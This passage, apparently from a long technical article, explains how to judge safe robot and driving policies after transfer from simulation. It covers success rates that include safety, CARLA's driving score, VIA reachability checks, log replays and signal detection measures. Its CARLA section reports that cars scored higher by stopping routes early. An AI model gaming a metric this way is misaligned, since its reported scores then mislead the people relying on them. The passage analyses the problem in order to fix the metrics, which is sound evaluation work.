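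Dropping the rule that ends the episode doesn't fully solve this, because a collision can leave a car wedged against another and unable to make progress. On CARLA's current leaderboard a collision doesn't stop the run, but Koran and colleagues found that many blocked cars and timeouts were direct consequences of an earlier collision.

### Success that already includes safety

A "success rate" often measures more than task skill. *ShieldVLA* (Tayal and Nambi, 2026) presents a way to make vision-language-action models safer. These models map camera images and a language instruction to robot actions. The paper's success rate counts an episode only if the robot reaches its goal without any safety violations. A second measure, cumulative safety cost, is the average total cost per episode.

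The success rate is a reasonable measure of what a user wants, but it can't show whether a robot is still able to reach the goal. Tayal and Nambi describe a model trained without any safety mechanism as the upper bound on task performance, yet it has the lowest success rate of all the models in four of the five test environments. On a task where a simulated Franka arm reaches past an obstacle, it succeeds in 10% of episodes with an average cost of 45.0, while ShieldVLA succeeds in 45% with an average cost of 3.5. The published figures don't show whether the model without a safety mechanism reaches the target most of the time but hits the obstacle on the way, or rarely reaches the target.

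To separate the two, a team has to count four outcomes. An episode can be a safe success, an unsafe success (the robot completes the task but breaks a constraint), a safe failure or an unsafe failure. Here are invented counts for 100 runs in simulation and 100 runs of each of two physical robots:

| | Safe success | Unsafe success | Safe failure | Unsafe failure | Task completed | Any violation |
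|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 80 | 10 | 8 | 2 | 90 | 12 |
| Robot C | 60 | 30 | 8 | 2 | 90 | 32 |
| Robot D | 60 | 10 | 28 | 2 | 70 | 12 |

By ShieldVLA's definition, the success rate fell from 80% to 60% for both robots. Robot C completes the task as often as before but has more violations, while robot D completes the task less often and has no more violations than before. A team that saw only the success rate would try to fix both robots in the same way.

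Reporting completion and violations as two totals is better, but it doesn't show how many violations occurred in successful runs. Completion in 90 runs and violations in 12 could describe a robot with 12 unsafe successes and no unsafe failures, or one with 2 unsafe successes and 10 unsafe failures. The first robot still completes the task when it breaks the constraint, possibly by taking a shortcut. The second fails in most of the runs where it breaks the constraint, which looks more like a loss of control. If a collision ends the run, a run with a collision can't be a success, so counts from the simulator and the robot are comparable only if both use the same rule.

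Tayal and Nambi normally train ShieldVLA's safety estimate on graded judgements of how dangerous each camera image looks. In one experiment, they replaced these with a plain signal for collision or no collision. The success rate of a simulated TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot, fell from 0.54 to 0.31, and its cost fell from 6.9 to 2.8. They interpret this as a collapse in task performance, which is plausible because a robot with much lower cost probably didn't fail by having more violations. But cost measures the total amount of violation, not the number of runs that contain one. If more runs had a small violation and fewer had a large one, both figures could fall even if the robot reached its goal just as often.

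Tayal and Nambi also changed the colours and lighting of the simulated scenes. On the recoloured TurtleBot course, the success rate of SafeVLA, an earlier method that uses a Lagrange multiplier, fell from 0.34 to 0.29 and its cost rose from 14.6 to 22.6. All of the lost successes could be runs that still reached the goal but touched something on the way. Tayal and Nambi argue that ShieldVLA's better safety under these changes involved no extra loss of task performance, because success rates changed by similar amounts for both methods. That doesn't follow, because the success rate includes safety. A method that avoids more violations without achieving a higher success rate may be reaching the goal less often.

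Other benchmarks define success similarly. Bench2Drive, a set of 220 short driving routes in CARLA, counts a route as a success only if its driving score is perfect (Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues, 2024, *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets*). A car that runs one stop sign and then finishes the route counts as a failure, just like a car that never leaves the start.

### The CARLA driving score

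A combined score can even reward a car for not driving. The main measure on CARLA's public leaderboard for automated driving systems is the driving score, which multiplies the percentage of the route completed by a penalty factor that starts at 1 and shrinks with each infraction.

Under the old rule in CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0*, every infraction multiplied the score by a fixed factor: 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.6 for hitting another vehicle, and 0.65 for hitting a static object. On a 10 km route, a car that hits one vehicle per kilometre and stops after 2 km has completed 20% of the route with two collisions, so it scores 20 × 0.6², or 7.2. If the same car finishes the route, it has ten collisions and scores 100 × 0.6¹⁰, or 0.6, about a twelfth of its score for stopping early.

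Stopping after 2 km is in fact close to the best it can do. If the car collects infractions at a steady rate, its score after a fraction x of a route of L kilometres is

100 × x × I^(xL)

where I is the factor by which the penalty shrinks per kilometre, here 0.6. The score is highest at x = −1/(L ln I), which gives 1.96 km for this car. Zimmerlin and colleagues did the same calculation for their version of TransFuser++. With an average route of 10.3 km and an estimated I of 0.43, the best stopping point was 1.18 km. For any I below 0.907, a car on a route of that length gains by stopping early.

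Zimmerlin and colleagues then programmed the car to stop after about 1.5 km. On CARLA's validation routes, its average route completion fell from 69% to 11%, and its driving score rose from 0.96 to 5.10 even though the car drove no better than before. All the good entries on the leaderboard had low route completion, so the team infers that they all stopped early, explicitly or implicitly. However, some may have got stuck, which would produce equally low figures.

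CARLA changed the rule in March 2025 and gave early stopping as the reason. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1* defines the penalty as

1 / (1 + Σ c × number of infractions)

where the sum runs over types of infraction and c is larger for worse ones: 1.0 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.7 for a vehicle, 0.6 for a static object. Zimmerlin and colleagues had earlier proposed a different fix, a normalised score that multiplies route completion by I itself. Since I depends on infractions per kilometre and not on their total, a longer drive doesn't automatically lower it. For the car that hits one vehicle per kilometre, the three rules give:

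| Scoring rule | Stops at 2 km | Finishes 10 km |
|---|---|---|
| Old product rule | 7.2 | 0.6 |
| Revised rule | 8.3 | 12.5 |
| Normalised score | 12 | 60 |

Both newer rules favour finishing the route. The normalised rule gives higher scores overall, so Zimmerlin and colleagues suggest harsher penalty factors for anyone who wants to keep scores in the old range. Gerstenecker and colleagues report that, with such factors, TransFuser++ scores 4.94 when it drives the validation routes without a planned stop.

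CARLA announced that stopping early would no longer raise a car's score under the revised rule. That is true if infractions come at a steady rate, but not if the hard part of the route comes last. A car that drives the first 5 km of a 10 km route without an infraction can stop there and score 50. If it continues and hits three vehicles in the second half, it finishes with 32. Under the normalised score with the original factors, it would finish with 86. The normalised score is therefore better at discouraging early stopping, although with enough collisions in the second half, stopping early would still score higher.

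Even a combined score with no incentive to stop is poor for diagnosis, because very different drives can have the same product. In *Safety2Drive*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested four driving systems in eight kinds of simulated scenario under the revised rule. One, TransFuser, scored 31.8 for right turns and 29.9 for passing oncoming traffic. It completed all of the right-turn routes but incurred heavy penalties, while it completed less than half of the passing routes with lighter penalties.

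LMDrive, a system built on a vision-language model, had the best average score in those tests and no infractions. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that its understanding of the scene helps it prevent violations. That interpretation is plausible for the five of eight scenarios in which it completed the whole route. In the scenarios with a sudden pedestrian crossing and with a car cutting in, however, LMDrive completed only 2% of the route, so the lack of infractions there is little evidence of caution.

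Koran and colleagues' tests on cars show the opposite problem, where a combined score hides an improvement. The version of TransFuser++ trained from scratch had fewer collisions per kilometre than a fine-tuned version (1.583 against 1.609) and got further along the routes, but its driving score was lower (4.88 against 5.07), which they attribute to other kinds of infraction. The gaps are small, but a team worried about collisions would still prefer the separate figures. CARLA's leaderboard reports completion and infractions per kilometre separately, so teams don't have to rely on the combined score.

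### Reading the two changes together

Once a team has matched the exposure, checked how runs end and separated task completion from safety, it can compare the change in cost with the change in reward. For each combination of changes after transfer, the table gives the most natural interpretation and an alternative explanation that would produce the same figures.

| Cost | Reward | What it suggests | Rival explanation |
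|---|---|---|---|
| Up | Up | Lost caution: the robot gains speed or shorter paths by taking more risk | The real motors are stronger than the simulated ones, so the same commands make the robot faster and harder to stop |
| Up | Steady | Lost caution: the robot can still do the task | The robot has lost a skill that only the constraint demands |
| Up | Down | Lost skill: the robot does everything worse | The robot has lost only caution, and collisions cut its runs short |
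| Steady | Up | Gained skill, or an easier task | The robot has cut its margin, and better precision hides the extra risk |
| Steady | Steady | Successful transfer | A smaller margin and a less cluttered room cancel out |
| Steady | Down | Lost skill that matters for the task but not for safety | The robot has become more cautious, and its worse control uses up the benefit |
| Down | Up | Gained skill, or an easier room | The robot's sensors miss light contacts that the simulator recorded |
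| Down | Steady | Better precision around hazards | The robot meets fewer hazards |
| Down | Down | Too much caution | The robot gets stuck before it reaches the hazards |

The rival explanations are plausible. LMDrive's two nearly motionless scenarios show how a car can avoid infractions by hardly moving. The robot that earned 1 point per metre fits the row where cost rises and reward falls, even though it had lost only margin.

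Higher cost with steady reward can result from lost skill, because staying within the constraint often takes skills that the task doesn't require. This combination deserves the most suspicion because it looks so clearly like lost caution. The wheeled robot can reach the door knowing only roughly where the boxes are, but to stay 5 cm behind a line on the floor, it has to locate the line to within a few centimetres. If its camera has slipped in its mount, the robot may still reach the door but be unable to stay behind the line.

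Zimmerlin and colleagues found an example in simulation. In one CARLA scenario, a car has to give way to an emergency vehicle approaching from behind. TransFuser++ fails because it has no rear camera and can't tell an emergency vehicle from any other vehicle with laser readings alone. Zimmerlin and colleagues conclude that the car needs a rear camera. The car can follow the road to its destination without one, so a team might infer from the scores that the policy puts too little weight on giving way, and respond with a stiffer penalty for blocking emergency vehicles.

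In the margin-and-scatter model, Robot A, which lost skill, crosses the line far more often than it did in simulation. Its average clearance is the same, so its paths are no shorter and its average reward hasn't changed. It fits the row for higher cost and steady reward, but the natural reading of that row is wrong for this robot. Robot B, which lost caution, passes 0.15 m closer to the line. Its shorter paths earn it slightly more reward, 0.15 units per pass at 1 unit per metre of clearance.

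A small gain in reward would therefore distinguish robot B from robot A in principle, but it would be hard to detect. If the reward per pass has a standard deviation of 2 units, a team would need about 1,400 passes in simulation and another 1,400 on the robot before a difference of 0.15 was two standard errors from zero. By measuring clearances, the team could tell the two robots apart after a few dozen passes.

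## Checking the robot's decisions as well as its outcomes

Measured clearances can show that a robot passes closer to boxes than it used to, but not whether the policy steered it there. A team can check this by recording every command the policy sends to the motors and working out where the robot would have gone if it had carried out each one perfectly. If the robot clips a box because its brakes acted late, the log will contain a command to slow down that would have stopped it in time if the brakes had worked perfectly. If the policy never sent such a command, or sent it too late for even perfect brakes, the policy's decision was at fault.

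A log that only marks each run as a success or a failure can't be used to check the robot's decisions. According to *Physical AI: Concepts, Techniques, and Challenges* (2026), the record needs the commanded actions, the executed actions, events along the way and outcomes. For runs with human takeovers, *Physical AI: A Survey of Models, Learning, Systems, and Open Challenges* (2026) recommends keeping the motion the policy proposed separate from the motion the robot executed under an operator's control.

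A command can also be wrong because the policy had the wrong information. *Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap in Reinforcement Learning-Based Industrial Dispatching through Execution Semantics* (2026) proposes recording four things: the action the policy chose, the computer system's response, the physical outcome and any human intervention. The error counts as the policy's if the data it received already showed whatever blocked the action, but not if that information was late or missing. The same rule is useful for collisions, because a robot that drives at a box its laser scanner measured correctly has a different fault from one whose scanner missed the box, even if both policies sent the same command.

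Watching videos of the runs takes less work. *WorldFailBench* (2026), a benchmark about robot failures, separates planning failures, such as closing a cabinet before putting the object in, from execution failures, such as dropping the object on the way. But its labels describe visible behaviour, and don't establish what inside the policy caused it. A video of the wheeled robot clipping a box wouldn't show what the scanner measured or what the policy commanded.

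### The VIA study

Qisong He, Xinmiao Huang and colleagues scored a policy's commands both in simulation and on a physical Jackal in *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation*. They call their method VIA. In simulation, a TurtleBot3 crosses a 10-by-10-metre arena with eight cylindrical obstacles, four in fixed places and four in random ones. At each step, the policy receives 20 laser distances, the distance and direction of the goal, and its previous command. It returns a forward speed and a turning speed. A run ends when the robot reaches the goal or collides, or after 300 steps.

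The study defines safety with two distances from an obstacle. Each step within 0.5 m adds 1 to the policy's cost, and coming within 0.4 m counts as a collision and ends the run. The policy therefore starts to incur cost 10 cm before a collision, which encourages it to keep a safety margin.

VIA limits the average cost of the worst runs instead of the average cost of all runs. The name for this quantity is conditional value at risk, or CVaR. In the main experiments, the worst tenth of runs may have an average cost of at most 10, which means about ten steps per run inside the 0.5 m zone. If C is the total cost of a run and α is 0.9, the definition is

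CVaR_α(C) = min over u of { u + E[max(C − u, 0)] / (1 − α) }

The best u is the cost that separates the worst tenth of runs from the rest. In the earlier example, a policy had zero cost in 90 runs out of 100 and a cost of 100 in the other ten. Here u is 0, the average cost is 10, and the CVaR is 10/0.1, or 100, which is ten times VIA's limit.

After training, He and colleagues check the policy's commands one state at a time:

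1. Take a state from a recorded run and let every number in the observation be wrong by up to 0.01.
2. Compute guaranteed limits on the commands the policy could return for any such observation. A tool called POLAR does this by passing a polynomial approximation, together with a bound on its error, through each layer of the network.
3. Take the lowest, middle and highest forward speed within those limits, and the same for turning speed, which gives nine commands.
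4. Work out the robot's path under each command for one control interval, the time until the policy next acts.
5. Count the state as safe if the robot stays more than 0.4 m from every obstacle on all nine paths.

The safety rate is the share of states that count as safe. The paths in step 4 come from a kinematic model, which describes motion without forces:

ẋ = v cos θ, ẏ = v sin θ, θ̇ = ω

Here x and y give the robot's position, θ is its heading, v is its forward speed and ω is its turning speed. The model leaves out mass, motor lag and wheel slip. He and colleagues note that only the limits in step 2 carry a guarantee. The rest tests sampled commands at a single time step, which doesn't prove that the moving robot is safe.

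They compared VIA with six other methods built on the same learning algorithm and network. TD3 and TD7 ignore cost, SAC-Lagrangian and RCPO limit average cost, and WCSAC and CVaR-CPO limit CVaR, as VIA does. All figures except average cost are percentages.

| Method | Success | Collisions | Average cost | Safety rate, successful runs | Safety rate, collision runs | Safety rate, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
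| TD3 | 76.7 | 15.0 | – | 98.9 | 85.2 | 98.4 |
| TD7 | 78.0 | 12.0 | – | 97.3 | 84.7 | 95.1 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 64.0 | 36.0 | 3.52 | 97.4 | 86.4 | 94.3 |
| RCPO | 90.0 | 4.0 | 1.17 | 98.5 | 91.7 | 97.4 |
| WCSAC | 88.0 | 12.0 | 1.79 | 97.5 | 88.1 | 95.6 |
| CVaR-CPO | 76.0 | 24.0 | 3.22 | 96.5 | 87.2 | 94.1 |
| VIA | 98.3 | 1.7 | 1.52 | 99.6 | 94.4 | 99.1 |

Training with a cost does not guarantee fewer collisions. SAC-Lagrangian, which has a cost limit, collided in 36.0% of runs, compared with 15.0% for TD3, which has no cost limit. He and colleagues attribute this to limiting average cost, which does not address the worst runs. The table only weakly supports that explanation, because RCPO also limits average cost and had fewer collisions than two of the three methods that limit CVaR.

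They put more weight on the comparison between RCPO and VIA. RCPO has the lowest average cost, but VIA has a higher safety rate and fewer collisions, so choosing by average cost alone would have led to the wrong policy. Choosing by safety rate can also go wrong, since TD3 has a higher overall safety rate than RCPO (98.4% against 97.4%) but nearly four times as many collisions.

The team also varied α, which sets how much of the cost distribution the limit covers.

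| CVaR limit applies to | Success | Collisions | Safety rate, successful runs | Safety rate, collision runs | Safety rate, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst 90% of runs (α = 0.1) | 86.0 | 12.0 | 99.5 | 87.3 | 98.7 |
| Worst 50% (α = 0.5) | 90.0 | 10.0 | 99.6 | 92.1 | 97.6 |
| Worst 10% (α = 0.9) | 98.3 | 1.7 | 99.6 | 94.4 | 99.1 |

Success and safety rose together as the limit focused more on the worst runs, except that the overall safety rate dipped in the middle row. He and colleagues conclude that avoiding the worst cases and completing the task are aligned goals in navigation. The link is partly arithmetic, because a collision ends the run. In the last two rows, every run without a collision reached the goal, so success could rise only if collisions fell. Any drawback of caution would be more likely to show up in travel time, which is not among their measures.

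### From the simulator to the Jackal

The team then ran the α = 0.9 policy on a physical Clearpath Jackal for 500 trials in a laboratory with the same layout as the simulation.

| | Simulation | Jackal |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 98.3% | 90.0% |
| Collisions | 1.7% | 8.0% |
| Safety rate, successful runs | 99.6% | 99.9% |
| Safety rate, collision runs | 94.4% | 91.0% |
| Safety rate, all runs | 99.1% | 99.2% |
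| Range of possible forward speeds | 0.019 m/s | 0.020 m/s |
| Range of possible turning speeds | 0.087 rad/s | 0.099 rad/s |

The results could suggest that the robot's decisions were unaffected by the move to hardware and only its execution got worse. He et al. come close to saying so. They attribute the lower success rate to the difficulty of physical deployment, including sensor noise and actuation delays, and take the nearly identical safety rates as a sign that the policy kept its safety margins.

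The overall safety rate is weak evidence for this because it averages over every state in a run, and almost any command passes the check on open floor. The reported checking times, about 2.5 seconds per state and 3.8 minutes per run, imply roughly 90 states per run. A safety rate of 99.2% therefore means less than one unsafe state per run on average. But a few bad commands are enough to make a robot hit a box, and TD3 collided in 15.0% of its simulated runs despite a safety rate of 98.4%.

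The overall figures are also hard to reconcile with the other rows. Weighting successful and collision runs by how often they happened gives the published overall rate of 99.2% for the Jackal, but in simulation it gives 99.5% instead of the published 99.1%. This weighting is rough, because averages over several training runs needn't combine exactly and the runs differ in length. Still, it suggests that unsafe decisions became about two thirds more common on the Jackal.

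In collision runs, the published safety rate fell from 94.4% in simulation to 91.0% on the Jackal, so the share of unsafe states rose from 5.6% to 9.0%. The policy may really have made worse decisions where they matter most. But the simulated figure is based on very few collisions, and the safety rate also depends on run length. If only the last five states before a collision are unsafe, the rate is 95% in a run of 100 states and 90% in a run of 50. The Jackal's rate could therefore be lower because it hit things sooner, even if it made the same mistakes as the simulated robot.

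Assuming ideal motion keeps late braking and wheel slip from affecting the score, but the check covers only one control interval. Suppose the interval is a tenth of a second and the robot is heading straight for a box at 0.5 m/s. It moves 5 cm per interval, so the check passes every command until the robot is within 5 cm of the 0.4 m limit. By then a real robot can't stop in time, so the check has already counted the decision that caused the violation as safe.

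The check may evaluate a different command from the one the robot received. VIA's policy also takes as input a running cost budget, which starts at u and falls when the robot enters the 0.5 m zone, but He and colleagues fix this input at its starting value for the check. The two commands may therefore differ in runs where the robot has already spent time close to obstacles, which are the runs of most interest.

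The simulated robot was also a small TurtleBot3, so some of the extra collisions may come from putting its policy on the larger, heavier Jackal. That would still be a loss of skill, though not one caused by errors in the simulator. The results are consistent with worse execution, but they don't rule out a loss of caution near obstacles. To test for that loss, the team could compute the safety rate only for states within, say, a metre of an obstacle and follow each command until the robot could have stopped.

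### Speed and room to stop

Checking whether a robot could still stop requires only its commanded speed and the room ahead of it. At speed v, a robot whose brakes respond after a delay τ and then slow it at a rate a needs a distance of

D = vτ + v²/(2a)

At 0.5 m/s, with a delay of 0.1 seconds and a deceleration of 1 m/s², D is 0.175 m. The team can count how often the policy commands a speed for which D exceeds the available distance, or record how much distance is left when the policy first commands the robot to slow down.

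The calculation is worth doing twice, once with the simulator's deceleration and once with the physical robot's. The first result shows whether the policy still slows down as it learned to, and the second shows whether that is enough on the physical robot. If the real brakes are half as strong, D grows to 0.30 m, and a policy that always leaves 0.20 m passes the first test and fails the second. The policy has kept its learned margin, but that margin is too small for the physical robot, as with robot A in the margin-and-scatter model.

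Speed also affects how bad a collision is. *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control* (2019), a study that included a physical robot, constrains the total energy of collisions, so the robot may touch a wall but not ram it. Kinetic energy grows with the square of speed, so a collision at half the speed has a quarter of the energy. A robot that touches more boxes after transfer but approaches them more slowly could still meet this constraint, and its commanded speeds would show that it had become gentler.

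Some of the cautious behavior in a robot's logs can come from its designers rather than its policy. *TRC* (2023) describes an earlier CVaR-limited policy that ran on a Jackal without further training. The robot never reversed, because its scanner covered only 270 degrees and the designers ruled out backward motion. Someone who compared logs without knowing this might attribute that caution to the policy.

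### Replaying the logs

An engineer can also feed the recorded observations back into the policy. Most deployed policies are deterministic, so the replay should return the logged commands. If it doesn't, something between the policy and the motors, such as a speed limiter, changed the commands. The log has to include every input, though, which for VIA means the running budget as well as the laser readings.

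The engineer can then put the simulated robot in the same position in a copy of the room and compare the policy's commands for the simulated and recorded readings. If the policy slows down for the clean simulated reading but not for the recorded one, something in the recorded reading failed to trigger the careful behaviour. If it sends the same command for both, sensing at that moment wasn't the problem. *Physical AI: Concepts, Techniques, and Challenges* recommends comparing sensor readings for matched states and measuring the delay from sensor to motor.

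The order of events matters when reading such a log. *Sim2Real-AD* (2026), which moves driving policies from the CARLA simulator to a real car, points out that unfamiliar observations lead to unreliable commands, which unfamiliar dynamics then distort further. The dynamics problem can also come first, as when a wheel slips, the robot ends up at an angle it rarely saw in training, and its next ten commands are poor. Counting bad commands would attribute ten errors to the policy when one slip led to them all, so it makes more sense to look for the first point at which the run went wrong.

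The reverse experiment holds the commands fixed and compares the motion. *A Sim-to-Real Integration Pipeline for Training and Deployment* (2026) replays simulated command sequences on a real robot, which gives the same demonstration in simulation and on hardware. Aljalbout and colleagues describe offline replay error, which is how far the simulated path drifts from the real one when the real robot's recorded actions are run in the simulator. Since the commands are identical, the drift can't come from the policy.

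These replays are also sometimes wrong. *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025) replayed the commands from hundreds of real attempts at three tasks in a simulator. The replay matched the real outcome, success or failure, in 79% of toy-packing attempts, 87% of rope-routing attempts and 91% of attempts to push a T-shaped block. Soft toys and ropes are harder to simulate than a wheeled robot on a flat floor, but a replay that gets one run in ten wrong won't help much in explaining collisions that occur in 8% of runs.

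### What the cost predictor expected

Many methods for safe reinforcement learning also train a cost critic, a network that predicts how much cost will follow from a given state and action. VIA's critic predicts a range of possible totals. The robot doesn't need the critic to drive, but a team can keep it and run it on the logs.

If the critic predicted a high cost ten steps before a collision, and a much lower one if the robot had turned away, the collision looks like lost caution, because the observations contained enough information to predict the danger and the policy drove on anyway. If the critic predicted no cost right up to the collision, that points towards lost skill, because either the danger was missing from the observations or the robot moved in a way not covered by the critic's training.

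However, the critic's predictions are not the policy's. In the coin experiment by Langosco et al., the network that predicted reward had learned a different goal from the policy. A critic can also be wrong about unfamiliar states. He et al. used measured costs to adjust the multiplier λ because they didn't trust their critic, which may have to judge states reached by earlier versions of the policy. Observations from a physical robot may be even less familiar to the critic. Before interpreting a warning that preceded a collision, the team should check how often the critic gives the same warning in runs that end safely.

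### Stop or carry on

Comparing warnings before a collision with warnings in harmless runs uses signal detection theory, which was also behind the earlier comparison of a nervous lookout with a sharp-eyed one. The theory assumes that an observer receives noisy evidence and responds when the evidence passes a threshold. It also applies to the policy's own decisions when the only choice is whether to stop.

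For the robot, let H be the share of approaches that require a stop in which it does stop, and F the share of harmless approaches in which it stops anyway. The theory gives two measures:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ (z(H) + z(F))

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.95) is 1.64. The sensitivity, d′, measures how well the robot tells the two kinds of approach apart. The criterion, c, measures how much evidence it takes to make the robot stop. Here are invented figures for the simulated robot, for robot A, which lost skill, and for robot B, which lost caution:

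| | Stops when it should | Stops when it needn't | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 95% | 5% | 3.3 | 0 |
| Robot A | 80% | 20% | 1.7 | 0 |
| Robot B | 80% | 0.7% | 3.3 | 0.8 |

Both physical robots miss 20% of the stops they should make. Robot A also makes more unnecessary stops, because it has become worse at telling a blocked path from a clear one. Robot B tells them apart as well as it did in simulation but needs stronger evidence before it stops. Its z(H) is 0.84 and its z(F) is −2.46, so d′ is unchanged and c is 0.81.

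The sign of c is easy to misread because its meaning depends on the response being measured. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) call a positive c conservative in *Sensitivity or Criterion?* because they study AI models that decide whether to act. When the response is stopping, a positive c means reluctance to stop, which is the opposite of caution. The same problem arises in *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), where a model inspects damaged buildings. A "conservative" criterion there means the model needs more evidence before it declares a building unsafe, so more people stay in damaged buildings.

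A team that tests its robot only with real hazards can't calculate either measure, because it can't count false stops. Robots A and B would both score 80% on that test. *Signal Detection Theory* (Wixted, 2026) describes testing only one of the two cases as a surprisingly common mistake in psychology, and it would be easy to make in a safety test.

The false stops also have to be frequent enough to measure. If robot B never stopped needlessly in 50 harmless approaches, F would be zero and z(F) infinite. A standard correction replaces the count of zero with half an error, which gives F = 0.01 and a d′ of 3.2. With no false stops in 500 approaches, the same correction gives F = 0.001 and a d′ of 3.9. Wixted prefers to change the test when scores are this extreme, which for a robot could mean adding more boxes that only just require a stop. The formulas also assume that the evidence varies equally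 in both kinds of approach. A team could avoid this assumption by varying the commanded speed below which it counts the robot as stopping. Each cutoff gives another pair of H and F, and the area under the curve through these pairs measures sensitivity.

There is some evidence that trained networks can lose caution or skill without losing the other. Dong and colleagues tested 44 language models on whether using a tool made sense in a particular situation. Within a family of models, sensitivity rose with size, but size did not determine the criterion, and two same-sized releases of one model had criteria on opposite sides of neutral. The researchers could also shift the criterion by adding a direction to a model's internal activations, and could make the shift permanent by training the model to copy its altered self, with no significant change in sensitivity. But training on the correct answers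 both raised sensitivity and moved the criterion. They also warn that a criterion calculated from yes-or-no labels depends on the mix of examples, so the robot should face the same set of approaches in simulation and in the laboratory.

A faulty sensor can produce the same measurements as a shifted criterion, which is a serious problem for this method. In *Signal detection measures cannot distinguish perceptual biases from response biases*, Witt, Taylor and colleagues simulated people judging whether lines were short (5 cm) or long (7 cm). Arrow-like tails made every line look 13% longer or shorter, as in a well-known visual illusion. The simulated observers always called a line long if it looked longer than 6 cm. The tails still changed c and did not change d′, just as if the observers had changed their rule.

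The same can happen to the robot. Suppose it should stop for a box 0.5 m away but not for one 1 m away, its distance readings have a scatter of 0.15 m, and it stops whenever the reading is below 0.75 m. It then stops for 95% of the near boxes and 5% of the far ones, as the simulated robot does. If the scanner reads 0.12 m too far, the robot still stops at readings below 0.75 m, but its rates fall to 80% and 0.7%, the same as robot B's. A policy that had lowered its threshold to 0.63 m would give the same rates without that scanner error.

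Witt and colleagues add that this confusion arises only when the error shifts both kinds of evidence. If the harmless approaches have no box, and the error affects only readings from boxes, a scanner that overestimates distance changes the evidence only when a box is present. The fault then lowers d′, the measure that should reflect a sensing problem. Psychologists can also use reaction times. Witthoft, Sha and colleagues (2018), in *Sensory and decision-making processes underlying perceptual adaptation*, used them to show that staring at a happy or sad face changes both how people see the next face and how much evidence they need to judge it. A simple feedforward policy takes the same time over every decision, so its timing can't be used this way.

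After zero-shot transfer, the objection applies to nearly every shift in c, because a fixed policy can stop less readily for the same boxes only if its observations have changed. The robot has lost skill if the scanner gives the wrong distance, and caution if the distance is right but the policy fails to slow down because the box is white. Putting a box at a measured distance and reading the scanner is enough to tell which has happened.

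## Experiments that change how cautiously the robot was trained

Teams use logs and replays to examine one policy at a time. They can also train a second policy in the same way except for the level of caution required, run both on the same robot, and compare how much each policy's constraint violations increase from simulation to hardware.

Suppose the team keeps the wheeled robot, the room and the simulator the same. It trains one policy with the ordinary collision budget and another with a stricter one, and each policy makes 100 runs in simulation and 100 on the robot. Here are invented counts of runs with a collision:

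| | Simulation | Robot | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary caution | 2 | 9 | 7 |
| Extra caution | 1 | 3 | 2 |

Moving to hardware adds 7 collisions under ordinary caution and 2 under extra caution, so extra caution reduces the increase by 5, a number called the difference of differences. In the robot column alone, the cautious policy has 6 fewer collisions, but one of those is unrelated to the move because the policy also had one fewer in simulation.

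The team should do the same subtraction for reward. If average reward falls from 9.0 in simulation to 8.6 on hardware for the ordinary policy, and from 8.5 to 8.1 for the cautious one, both policies lose 0.4. Extra caution then lowers reward by 0.5 in both settings but doesn't change how much reward the robot loses when it moves to hardware.

The comparison between the policies can depend on whether the team subtracts the simulated collision rate from the hardware rate or divides the hardware rate by it. If the cautious policy had collided in only 1 of 1,000 simulated runs, its rise of 2.9 collisions per 100 runs would still be smaller than the ordinary policy's rise of 7, but its collision rate would have grown thirtyfold, compared with 4.5-fold for the ordinary policy. Subtracting shows how many collisions the extra caution prevents, while dividing shows how badly the simulator underestimated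 each policy's risk.

Either way, the comparison needs many hardware runs. Even if the simulated rates are known exactly, the difference of 5 has a standard error of about 3.3 with 100 robot runs per policy, so it is only 1.5 standard errors from zero. The team would need about 180 robot runs per policy for the difference to reach two standard errors.

### Why an unchanged policy can exceed its budget

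In *SPiDR*, Yarden As and colleagues ran this kind of comparison on two physical robots, a small race car and a four-legged Unitree Go1. They trained the less cautious policies with ordinary domain randomization, applying the cost budget to the average over all the simulators. They trained the more cautious ones with their own method, also called SPiDR, which adds one term to the cost. Setting that term's weight to zero gives ordinary domain randomization, so the two kinds of training differ only in that weight.

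The term is based on a bound on what a policy can cost in the real world:

J_C(π, real) ≤ J_C(π, simulated) + γL/(1 − γ) × average mismatch

The discount factor γ is a number below 1 that multiplies a cost once for each step of delay, so later costs count for less. L is the most that expected future cost can change when the robot's state changes by one unit. The mismatch at a step is the Wasserstein distance between the next states in the simulator and in reality, which is roughly how far the simulated states would have to move, on average, to match the real ones. The bound averages this distance over the states and actions that the policy visits in simulation.

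Suppose, with invented numbers, that γ is 0.99 and L is 5 per metre, so that moving the robot by 20 cm can change the expected number of future collisions by at most one. If the mismatch averages a tenth of a millimetre per step, the second term is 99 × 5 × 0.0001, or about 0.05. A policy with a simulated cost of 0.02 could then have a real cost of up to 0.07, because the small error recurs at every step.

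The bound compares the cost of the same policy π in simulation and on the robot. The proof in *SPiDR* allows the real cost to be higher or lower than the simulated cost by up to the same amount. Two policies with the same simulated cost can also have different real costs if one of them spends more time in states where the simulator is inaccurate.

An example in the appendix of *SPiDR* shows how little mismatch it takes. A policy chooses once between two actions, and each can lead to a state that earns reward but also incurs cost at every later step. With the paper's error parameter set to 0.05, the chances of ending up in that state are:

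| | Every simulator | Real world |
|---|---|---|
| First action | 55% | 60% |
| Second action | 50% | 55% |

The budget allows 55%. Training picks the first action because it earns more reward and exactly meets the budget in every simulator. In the real world, that action exceeds the budget and only the second is safe. This happens however small the error is, because the policy uses the whole budget in simulation and leaves no margin.

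### A penalty for disagreement among simulators

Nobody can measure the mismatch before the robot has run, so *SPiDR* uses disagreement among simulators as a substitute. Each training step works like this:

1. One simulator computes the robot's next state, as in ordinary domain randomization.
2. Several other simulators, with different physical parameters, each predict the next state from the same starting state and action.
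3. The program computes the variance of the predictions for each part of the state, such as a position or a speed, and adds these variances up to get v.
4. It records the cost of the step as c + wv instead of c, where w is a fixed weight.

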